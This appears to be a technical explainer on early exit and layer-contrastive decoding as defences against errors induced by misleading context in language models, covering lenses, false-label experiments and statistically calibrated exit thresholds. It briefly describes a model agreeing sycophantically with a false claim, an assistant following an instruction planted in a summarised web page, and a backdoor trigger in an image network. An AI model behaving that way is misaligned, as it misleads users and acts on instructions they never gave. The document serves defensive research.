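# Early exit and layer-contrastive decoding as safeguards against errors that come from the context

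## Reading an answer from each layer of a language model

Early exit and layer-contrastive decoding change a language model's output by using predictions from partway through its computation, without retraining the model. A language model passes its input through a series of processing steps, called layers, and normally only the last layer determines the output. Early exit takes the answer from an intermediate layer instead. Layer-contrastive decoding subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's, which favours words whose score rose between the two.

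Engineers first built early exit to save computing time. It might also serve as a safeguard when something misleading in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given a right one. If the misleading material takes effect only in the later layers, an earlier layer may still yield the right answer. Testing this requires a way to get an answer from a layer that has no output of its own.

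### From text to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may become several tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called the hidden state, and passes the hidden states through its layers in order. Producing one new token usually takes a complete pass through the layers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives the example of a 28-layer model, which runs all 28 layers both for the word "the" in a stock phrase and for the final digit of a calculation.

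Each layer adds something to the hidden state and leaves the rest in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, in slightly simplified form, as

h_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l + MLP_l

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l. Attn_l is the contribution of the layer's attention mechanism, which brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP_l is the contribution of a small network that works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. The hidden state after the last layer is the sum of the token's starting representation and everything the layers have added. Attention matters most for errors that come from the context, because only attention can carry a false example or a planted instruction from earlier in the prompt to the position where the model produces its answer.

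After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (Norm in the formulas below) and multiplies it by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

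Decoding is the step that chooses a token from these probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy search, always takes the most probable token, while sampling methods draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities or a trimmed version of them. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding rules, lists among their advantages that they work at inference time and don't change the model's weights.

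### The logit lens

Every layer's hidden state has the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step too early. That is the logit lens, a technique from 2020:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The formula gives a full set of next-token probabilities, p_l, for any layer l. At the last layer, p_l is the model's ordinary output. At an earlier layer, using the formula is equivalent to removing all the layers after it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the final prediction depends on h_l plus the sum of everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets this sum to zero.

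Reading the layers in order shows how a prediction develops. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The obvious continuation, C, might enter the twenty most probable tokens at layer 6, then rise in rank and reach first place only at the end.

Answers read from the first layers are of little use. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's top choices were among the ten most common tokens in the language, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of those early choices. Gupta and colleagues explain that attention has not yet gathered information from the context in the early layers,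 and without it the best guess is a common word.

The same study looked at multiple-choice questions, which are closer to the tests that matter for safeguards. In the first half of the layers, the permitted options (A, B, C and D, say) rose to the top of the ranking, and the models chose between them only in the second half. Gupta and colleagues checked this by transplanting hidden states from a sentiment question, whose options are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. A transplant in the early layers had no lasting effect, and the model still answered with a letter. After a transplant in the later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". An early exit therefore needs a layer late enough for the model to have worked on the question but early enough that the misleading part of the prompt has not yet affected the answer, and such a layer may not exist.

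### Misreadings, and the tuned lens

The output step fits the last layer because the two were trained together. Middle layers may hold the same information in a different arrangement, and the logit lens then outputs noise. On the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no sensible predictions from the lens before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the latest input token instead of a plausible next token.

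Even where its readings look reasonable, the logit lens also gives some tokens too much probability on average and others too little. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the average prediction at each layer with the average final prediction, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias of this size can distort an early-exit experiment. For example, if the lens gives the word "positive" too much probability at layer 12 whatever the input, that layer will seem to predict a positive answer even when it does not encode one.

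The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as the remedy, inserts a small correction before the output step:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l · h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts the hidden state of layer l into the form that the output step uses, and the vector b_l approximates what the skipped layers would have added on average. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate pair for each layer. They froze the model, ran ordinary text through it, and adjusted A_l and b_l to bring the corrected prediction at layer l as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The corrections greatly reduced bias and improved text prediction at every depth. They also carry over between related models. A set trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as a set trained on Vicuna itself.

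*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) follows a model as it completes the "best of times" line with "worst". The logit lens shows the answer starting to form at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows this six layers earlier. When a behaviour seems to appear late in a model, this may therefore be partly due to the lens.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, right or wrong, and Barez and colleagues report evidence that it skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. This bias towards the final layer is a weakness when the goal is to find a correct answer that the final layer has lost. Both lenses also show only what can be recovered from a hidden state. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be overwritten later, and information the model relies on may never rank first. This limit is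 serious for explaining how a model works, but less so for a safeguard, which needs the recovered answer to be accurate whether or not later layers would have used it.

### Early exit and "overthinking"

Early exit is older than the lenses and comes from image recognition. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added one or two extra classifiers at intermediate depths of an image network. At each one, the system computes the entropy of the predicted labels, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on a single label. If the entropy is below a set threshold, the system returns that label; otherwise the image continues through the network. With LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, 94% of the images exited at the first added classifier, and the network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor with no loss of accuracy. The gain was smaller for deeper networks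 such as ResNet, which ran 1.9 times as fast and lost about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

That work aimed only to save time. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) found that later layers sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, a pattern it named overthinking. (The word now also describes a separate problem, in which models write needlessly long chains of reasoning.) One of the paper's networks, VGG-16, classified 59% of a set of small photographs correctly. The figure rose to 75% when an image counted as correct if any of six intermediate classifiers or the final one had it right. Across the paper's networks and datasets, up to half of all errors came from overthinking.

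The 75% overstates the possible gain, since seven attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer, and a working system has to choose among them without knowing the label. Kaya and colleagues tried the obvious rule of stopping at the first classifier whose confidence passes a threshold. With the original network unchanged, the best result was 60.4%, compared with 58.6% for the full network. The rule gained so little because it passed over correct early answers that were later lost. Their average confidence was only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

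Early exit did far better against a planted backdoor. Kaya and colleagues tested a VGG-16 network with a backdoor that made it label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. The network classified only 12% of such pictures correctly, but its fourth intermediate classifier got 87% right, and the confidence rule raised the system's accuracy to 84%. The misleading feature took effect late, after an earlier layer could already support the right answer. A safeguard for language models would need the same pattern.

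Text classifiers showed overthinking too. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested whether ALBERT, a language model of that period, could tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Its error rate rose after the tenth layer even as its confidence kept growing. Their method stops once several successive layers agree, regardless of confidence. It raised ALBERT's average score over a set of language tasks from 84.4 to 85.1 while running 1.57 times as fast. The same rule slightly reduced the accuracy of BERT, a related model. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's middle layers had never fed an output step during its original training. The same is true of most language models today.

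All these systems trained a classifier for each exit. In a modern language model, the logit lens can replace these classifiers and needs no extra training. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) use it this way in *Overthinking the Truth*. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) restricts the vocabulary to the possible labels, stops at the first layer where a label's probability exceeds a threshold, and returns that label.

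Early exit is becoming less useful as a way to save time. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many layers a model could skip if an ideal rule chose the exits and accuracy fell by no more than about five points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7% of its layers, the newer Llama 3 8B 0.2% and Qwen2 7B none, although OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model could skip 7.3%. Post-training, the instruction and preference training that follows a model's basic training on text, tended to reduce the share of layers that could be skipped. These figures do not settle the value of early exit as a safeguard, because the study let a model stop only where an intermediate layer already resembled the final one, whereas a safeguard is useful only where the two disagree and the earlier one is right. A safeguard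 can also run every layer and then discard the last ones.

### Errors from the context and errors from missing knowledge

A context-induced error is a wrong output caused by something misleading in the prompt. One form is false imitation, in which the model repeats errors found in the prompt's examples. For example, if a prompt labels several vegetables "sport" and then asks for the label of "beet", the model may answer "sport". Halawi and colleagues conjecture that in such cases the model has the right answer available but still outputs the wrong one.

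Sycophancy occurs when a model adopts a user's stated view even though it is wrong. For example, a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Is that right?" and the model agrees, although it would have said Canberra if simply asked for the capital.

In prompt injection, the misleading material is text planted in the model's input that contains instructions the user did not intend. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a certain brand of headphones, and the summary ends with that recommendation. The summary may contain no false statements, but the assistant has done a task the user never set. An earlier layer would therefore have to preserve the user's request, rather than a fact as in the other two cases. Injection also usually has an author, who can try another wording if the first one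 fails.

Models also make many mistakes that the context does not cause. For example, a model may give the wrong birth year for an obscure poet. Wang and colleagues use the common term hallucination for such plausible but incorrect content. Asking the question alone, without the examples, the opinion or the document, gives the model's zero-shot answer and helps tell the two classes of error apart. If that answer is also wrong, the context did not cause the error.

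The case for early exit is weaker for these errors, because a fact that is missing from the whole model is missing from its early layers too. Layer-contrastive decoding nevertheless began as a way to reduce factual mistakes. Wang and colleagues summarize DoLa, a method from 2023, as relying on the observation that factual knowledge sits in particular layers. DoLa aims to bring out facts that the model has stored but would otherwise not output.

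## False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues tested early exit against false imitation by filling prompts with wrongly labelled examples and reading an answer from every layer of the model. They were concerned that a model that continues a pattern will also continue the mistakes in it. For instance, an inexperienced programmer who shows a coding model insecure code is more likely to get insecure code back.

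### How the experiment works

Each prompt contains up to 40 examples of a text classification task, followed by a new text for the model to classify. For film reviews, an example pairs the review "Well-rounded tribute" with the answer "Positive", and the prompt ends with another review and a blank for the answer. Fourteen of the 15 datasets cover sentiment, hate speech and attitudes in tweets, paraphrases, whether one sentence follows from another, and the topics of texts and questions. The other is a toy dataset called Unnatural, in which the model classifies things as vegetables, sports or animals. Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters. Eight had only basic training on text, and three were instruction-tuned versions of older models. The most recent was Llama 2 7B, from 2023.

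The examples had four kinds of labels. Correct labels served as the baseline. With permuted labels, each class consistently took another class's label within a prompt, so all business articles might be labeled "science", all science articles "world", and so on in a cycle. With random labels, articles of the same class could have different labels. In the half-correct condition, half the examples had correct labels and half had permuted ones.

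Language models often lean towards one label regardless of the text. On a paraphrase task, one model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whether or not the two sentences matched. Halawi and colleagues therefore measured calibrated accuracy, which compares a label's probability on one input with its probabilities across the dataset. In a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median. With four labels, the probability has to be in the top quarter of that label's values. Calibration also removes the logit lens's constant bias towards particular labels.

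Calibration makes the results harder to apply to a deployed system, because it needs a balanced batch of texts and a chatbot usually handles one question at a time. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers gave noisier answers and did no better than chance on some datasets, although overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

False labels made the final answers less accurate. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, calibrated accuracy with 40 examples was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 0.15 lower with random labels and 0.12 lower with half-correct labels. On most datasets the gap widened with more examples. Halawi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J was copying the false labels or just making more errors in general. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label about twice as often with 40 examples as with none, which points to copying.

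### Accuracy at each layer

In the early layers, correct and false examples led to about the same accuracy. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this depth the critical layer and place it where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. It was at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. Because the critical layer was similar across such different tasks, an operator using early exit as a safeguard could set one exit layer for a model instead of one for each task.

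The following table compares the full model with an early exit. The figures are average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets, in percent.

| Model and exit layer | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, early exit | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
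| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Exiting early raised GPT-J's score by ten points when the examples were false and lowered it by a point and a half when they were correct. That is a good tradeoff, but GPT-J still scored 16 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap for the full model was 28 points, so exiting early narrowed it by about two fifths. GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX gained 2.7 and 0.9 points, but with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each figure, neither gain is clearly different from zero.

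Early exit looks better when the results are counted by dataset. Under permuted labels, exiting Llama 2 7B after layer 19 beat the full model on all 16 tasks in the count, which adds Unnatural and a variant of the film reviews to the original 14. The weakest models in the study, including Pythia-12B, still improved on 11 of the 16. However, these counts don't measure the size of each gain, and Halawi and colleagues give no rule for choosing the exit layer in advance. They also use different layers in different analyses. GPT-NeoX exits at layer 32 in the averages and layer 27 in the counts, and GPT2-XL exits at layers 30 and 36 respectively. If they chose these layers after looking at the accuracy curves, an operator who has to choose one beforehand will probably see somewhat smaller gains.

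To find which part of the late layers does the harm, Halawi and colleagues removed the attention and the MLPs separately. Under permuted labels, GPT-J reached 47.6% without its late attention, about the same as with the early exit, but only 38.0% without its late MLPs, barely above the full model. This fits the idea that attention carries the false labels forward from the examples. The early exit had improved the other two models only slightly, and removing the late attention made GPT-NeoX's results slightly worse.

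### The heads that copy false labels

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head draws information from its own pattern of earlier positions. One previously known type, the induction head, repeats sequences. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give the example of a text that mentions a model called "Llama 0". When the word "Llama" comes up again, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes "0" more likely.

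Halawi and colleagues suspected that some attention heads use a looser version of this mechanism, matching classes of things instead of exact words. They call these false induction heads. In the earlier example of vegetables labelled "sport", such a head attends from "beet" to the labels of the other vegetables and raises the score of "sport".

A false induction head, then, should attend to labels, pick out the labels of examples in the same class as the new input, and make those labels more likely. The first two properties can be combined in a single number, the prefix-matching score:

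PM_h = Σ_same Att_h(x, y_i) − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_other Att_h(x, y_i)

Att_h(x, y_i) is the attention from head h to the label y_i of example i when the model processes the new input x. The first sum runs over the examples whose true class matches that of x, the second runs over all the others, and K is the number of labels. Suppose the input is "beet" and a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels that follow vegetables and 20% in total on the labels that follow sports and animals. With three labels, its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the labels would score zero if the prompt had equal numbers of examples from each class.

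Halawi and colleagues computed the score for every head on the toy dataset Unnatural. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. This is suggestive, but it is only a correlation. So they set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero and ran the 14 real datasets again. On average, the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels shrank by 38.9%, while accuracy with correct labels fell by a little over one percentage point. As a control, they removed five randomly chosen heads, which barely reduced the gap and widened it on some datasets. They had selected the heads using only Unnatural, so the improvement on the other 14 datasets can't come from tuning the choice to those tasks.

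The gap shrank less on average with the other kinds of false labels, by 31.5% for random labels and 15.1% for half-correct ones. Results varied widely between datasets. On SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the five heads widened the gap for half-correct labels by about 20%. Some of this variation is probably noise, because a small change can be a large percentage of a small gap. On one paraphrase dataset with random labels, even removing the five random heads seemed to close 47% of the gap.

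Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the heads promote the labels they attend to. They applied the logit lens to each head's output separately and compared how much it raised the permuted label with how much it raised the correct one. For the five heads, the difference averaged 6.5 logits in favour of the permuted label, compared with −0.04 (standard deviation 0.41) across 100 random sets of five heads. The five heads clearly favour the permuted label, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. The lens rescales a head's small contribution as if it were a complete hidden state, so 6.5 isn't the amount by which these heads shift the model's final scores.

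More than 60% of the gap under permuted labels remained after the removal. On Unnatural, removing more heads helped further, up to 75 heads. Halawi and colleagues say the remaining gap may exist because they missed some of the responsible components, or because setting a head to zero disrupts later layers. They suggest replacing each head's output with its average value, which should disrupt the model less.

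### A mistake or a new labelling?

A serious objection is that following permuted labels isn't an error, because the labels are consistent. A person who saw 40 news articles with every business story marked "science" might conclude that this was the labeling scheme and follow it. A model that does the same has learned the task it was shown, so an early exit would make it worse at following its user.

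Other researchers have scored this behaviour as a skill. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a model that followed flipped labels perfectly would score 0% against the true labels. Small models hardly changed their answers, GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing, and larger models fell well below 50%. The study counts this as an ability that emerges with scale. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) also uses the flipped labels as its answer key. It counts instruction-tuned models' weaker ability to follow flipped labels as a loss, and partly restores that ability by training models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped "hate" for "non-hate" in its examples and marked models correct when they made the same swap.

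Halawi and colleagues ran a control to test the objection that the model merely learns a code. If it does, the meaning of the labels shouldn't matter, so they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in the film-review task with "A" and "B" and repeated the test with incorrect examples. The early layers did better than chance with the original labels but not with "A" and "B". Halawi and colleagues conclude that the truth of the labels is an important factor in their results.

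This answers only part of the objection. The control shows that the early layers draw on what "positive" and "negative" mean, and a full account has to include this. But "A" has no true meaning in a film review, so the early layers should perform at chance even if the later layers do learn a code. Halawi and colleagues also saw accuracy decline in the later layers with "A" and "B". With those labels, the supposedly incorrect examples only state a different convention, and a model whose accuracy drops has learned that convention. So the late decline alone can't show that a model has been misled.

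In tests of 15 prompt formats for the film reviews, accuracy under false labels rose and then fell across the layers in ten. All ten used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. The four formats without this pattern used "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", or star ratings. In the remaining format, the model did badly even with correct examples. Early exit seems to help mainly when the answer is a word already associated with the text, which is a narrower benefit than recovering whatever the model knows.

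Ye and colleagues studied the late layers in more detail by giving models false sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and then asking for 3+3. All six models they tested learned to add the extra one, and the better ones did so almost every time after eight examples. In Gemma 2 9B, they found that the early layers work out the ordinary sum. When the next token in an example is one higher than expected, certain heads encode the difference. Later heads retrieve this information at the final equals sign and add one to the answer. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with the outputs the heads produce for ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task dropped from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

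Ye and colleagues see the false-label experiments as the same two-step process, in which the model first classifies the text and then permutes the label. On that view, the right answer in the middle layers is an intermediate result, and stopping there corrects an error only if the user didn't want the second step. Gemma also relied on the same six heads for tasks that people might well want done, such as adding in base 8 and decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed amount. Ye and colleagues warn that removing heads like these to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. The warning also applies to early exit, because an exit at layer 19 of Llama 2 7B would skip layers 29 to 31, where they found the corresponding heads. The small drop in performance under correct labels in the table above understates what a user could lose, because none of those tasks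 requires a model to learn an unfamiliar rule.

The objection is weaker when the examples follow no consistent rule. Random labels give the model no code to learn, and half-correct labels contradict one another, yet both reduced accuracy, and in both cases an earlier layer did better than the last. The objection is also weaker when the prompt states the task, as some of Halawi and colleagues' prompts do. One tells the model to determine whether a tweet supports atheism and to answer yes, no or neither, so an example that labels a supportive tweet "no" conflicts with the instruction. The prompts for news topics and film reviews leave the model to infer the task.

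*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* defines the labels in the prompt for every task, for example "stone" for sports and "cloud" for business, and then gives false examples that break the definition. The odd labels were meant to stop models from relying on datasets they had memorised, but because the prompt defines them, a model that copies the false examples also contradicts the prompt's definition. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate layer and then dropped on all eight of the paper's classification tasks. This result is better evidence of a real error than the control with "A" and "B".

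### Newer models and other kinds of falsehood

That study is also the closest to a replication on a newer model. It used Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions of both trained further to give better answers at intermediate layers, and it set the exit layer separately for each input. But its plots of accuracy by layer come from the specially trained Llama 3 8B, so they are weaker evidence about models without that training. Belrose and colleagues had earlier used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in other models, including a small version of BLOOM, so the result is unlikely to be just an artefact of the logit lens.

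Most of the recent evidence on models with stronger post-training concerns their final answers. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples with correct or inverted labels. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly without examples, 92.5% after eight correct examples, and 47.4% after eight inverted ones. False examples can evidently still mislead this model despite its post-training.

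The same results raise a doubt about the copying explanation. On film reviews, the model gave the inverted label 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. On news topics, it gave the true label in 43.9% of cases, the label suggested by the examples in 20.8%, and another label in about 35%. A model that had learned the new code, or was mainly copying, would have chosen the suggested label far more often. Llama seems to have become confused instead. Removing false induction heads would be less useful against confusion than against copying. The comparison with GPT-J isn't exact, since Krishna Kumar used eight examples and Halawi and colleagues used up to 40.

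Larger models may be more susceptible to misleading examples. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that the bigger models in the Qwen3 family were better at learning from ordinary examples but also more likely to give the answer that misleading examples suggested. It also tested frontier models, and concluded that scale alone doesn't reliably teach a model when the context should override what it knows. In the small Qwen3-4B Base, the study looked for individual MLP units that become more active when the examples are added and that directly favour the misleading answer. The best candidates were concentrated in layers 33 to 35, at the very end of the model, though the study cautions that earlier layers may also be involved. Halawi and colleagues also pointed to late layers, but the two studies agree less well on the role of MLPs, since removing the late ones did almost nothing for GPT-J.

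The middle layers may be harder to use when a prompt mixes true and false examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used two tasks that require a model to infer a rule from examples, some of them corrupted. The middle layers encoded both the correct rule and the corrupted one, and the late layers resolved the conflict. Disabling the heads responsible reduced the loss of accuracy by more than 10%. In these tasks the model has no prior knowledge of the answer, and exiting before the conflict is resolved could produce an answer based on either rule.

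In all the experiments so far, the model gives only a single label or a short answer. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from a preliminary test on injected instructions, they studied only classification with many false examples. They argue that consistent errors are realistic because people make them too, as when a programmer always uses the wrong name for a method. False examples can also harm longer answers. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) gave models worked solutions with faulty reasoning, and 40 of them halved accuracy on both questions about dates and school mathematics problems. Early exit would be harder there than in classification, because the early layer would have to produce a good next word at every step, and any mistake that got through would become part of the context for the rest of the answer.

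The layers may process a single false statement differently from a set of false examples. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied routine requests that contain a factual error, which models often carry out without comment even though their internal states show that they have detected it. When a model failed to correct the error, its early layers paid only about 0.6 times as much attention to the faulty part of the request as when it did correct it, while its late layers paid 2 to 2.3 times as much. The tendency to comply had already formed in the middle layers. With false examples, late attention made GPT-J's output worse, and removing it helped. In these requests, the late layers attend to the error after the decision has largely been made, so discarding them would leave the model just as likely to comply.

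## Choosing when to stop, with a statistical guarantee

Halawi and colleagues stopped every input at the same layer and gave no rule for choosing that layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, by Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, stops each input at the first layer whose prediction is confident enough. It uses a statistical test to set the required confidence, which limits how much accuracy the model loses on average by using its context instead of answering the question without it.

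### Stopping at the first confident layer

Confidence-based exit came to text generation as a way to save time. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, a system built on T5, which has one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. After each layer of the output stack, CALM computes a confidence score for the next token, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the score reaches a threshold, CALM outputs the token and skips the remaining layers. If no score reaches the threshold, CALM uses the last layer's prediction.

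Attention at each layer uses earlier tokens' hidden states from that layer, so exiting early leaves some of those states missing. CALM fills them in by copying the exit layer's state to the skipped layers. In a news summarization test with an eight-layer decoder, each token exited at the first layer whose top prediction matched the final layer's. The model used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored almost the same as the full model's. In practice, the final layer's prediction isn't available in advance, but with a confidence threshold CALM still ran up to about three times as fast as the full model.

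Schuster and colleagues set the threshold so that the early output stays close to the full model's, either in its wording or in its score against reference answers. This is the wrong goal for a safeguard, because if a false example misleads the full model, an early exit that repeats the mistake still satisfies the guarantee. The later scheme in *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem. It drafts several tokens with the early layers, then uses the remaining layers to check and correct them, which restores the full model's answer, including any error that came from the context.

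### Falling back to the question alone

Wynn and colleagues use the zero-shot answer as their baseline instead. For a classification task, their system works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question with its context. From the middle layer onwards, compute the probability of each permitted label at every layer.
2. At the first layer where the highest probability reaches the threshold λ, return that label.
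3. If no layer reaches λ, including the last, run the model on the question alone and return that answer.

Suppose a company sorts support tickets with a prompt whose examples contain labelling mistakes, and the threshold λ is 0.7. If "billing" has a probability of 0.58 at layer 16 and first passes 0.7 at layer 19, the system answers "billing" and skips the remaining layers. If no label gets above 0.65 at any layer, the system discards the examples and classifies the ticket without them, which takes a second run. If λ were too high for any layer to reach, the system would ignore the context every time.

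To compare thresholds, Wynn and colleagues define a loss for each question:

loss(λ) = error with context at threshold λ − error on the question alone

In classification, each error is 0 or 1, so the loss is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if it didn't change whether the answer was right. The average loss over many questions, called the risk, is the accuracy that the system loses by using the context. A tolerance of 0.05 allows the system to be up to five percentage points less accurate than the model would be without context. This standard is relative, so if the model gets 60% of the questions right on its own, a system that gets 55% right still meets it.

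### Testing the thresholds

If we set λ by trying several values on a sample of questions and keeping one whose average loss is below the tolerance, we may pick a bad threshold that did well by luck. The more values we try, the more likely this is. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested this rule on Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same block of layers up to four times and can stop after any pass. The chosen thresholds lost at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development data, but on new questions they lost more than that on most of the benchmarks.

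Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that its true risk is above the tolerance. The test uses a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. It produces a p-value, which limits the probability of seeing an average loss this low if the threshold were in fact too risky. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple version is

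p = exp(−2n(ε − m)²)

where n is the number of calibration questions, ε is the tolerance and m is the observed average loss, provided that m is below ε. Learn-then-Test normally uses a tighter formula, called the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, with the same inputs.

The user also sets δ, the acceptable probability that the procedure approves a threshold that is too risky. A typical value is 10%. Testing 20 thresholds separately at 10% would give many chances for a mistake, so the procedure has to correct for this. One option is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. Another, which Schuster and colleagues used, is to fix an order in advance, usually from the highest threshold to the lowest, test each one at the full 10% and stop at the first failure. This needs no division, because the procedure can only go wrong if it approves the first bad threshold it comes to. Either way, the result is a guarantee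 of the form

P(risk of the chosen threshold ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. The guarantee holds for any model, even one with poor confidence scores, though poor scores may mean that few thresholds pass.

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, recommended a method that saves more computation than Learn-then-Test but needs a stronger assumption, that accuracy improves, on average, from each exit to the next. They argued that any practical early-exit system depends on this anyway. False examples break the assumption by making the later layers less accurate than the middle ones. Wynn and colleagues also found that, on many of their datasets, the risk rose and fell irregularly as they changed the threshold. They chose Learn-then-Test because it remains valid in that case.

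### Giving credit for helpful context

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but the loss here can be −1. Schuster and colleagues had set negative losses to zero, a step known as clipping. Suppose that, in 100 questions, the context makes 10 right answers wrong, corrects 15 wrong ones and leaves 75 unchanged. The true average loss is (10 − 15)/100 = −0.05, so the context helps overall. After clipping, the average is 10/100 = 0.10, and a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject the threshold.

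Wynn and colleagues rescale the losses instead. For a loss between −1 and 1, they add 1 and divide by 2, and do the same to the tolerance:

(0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.525

Losses of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1. In the example, the rescaled average is (15 × 0 + 75 × 0.5 + 10 × 1)/100 = 0.475, which is below 0.525. The rescaling is valid because adding a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which of two values is larger, so the original risk is below 0.05 exactly when the rescaled risk is below 0.525.

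The next table shows an invented calibration run with 2,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.10. The p-values come from the simple formula above, with the rescaled tolerance of 0.525.

| Threshold λ | Average loss | Rescaled loss | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.495 | 0.03 | approve |
| 0.8 | −0.02 | 0.490 | 0.01 | approve |
| 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.08 | approve |
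| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.510 | 0.41 | stop |

The system would use 0.7 because the lowest approved threshold allows the most early exits. The observed loss at 0.6 was 0.02, which is also within the tolerance, but 2,000 questions are too few to rule out a true loss above 0.05.

Rescaling halves the distance between the observed loss and the tolerance, so under the simple formula the test needs four times as many questions to reach the same p-value. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, the credit for helpful context outweighed this disadvantage.

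### What the experiments found

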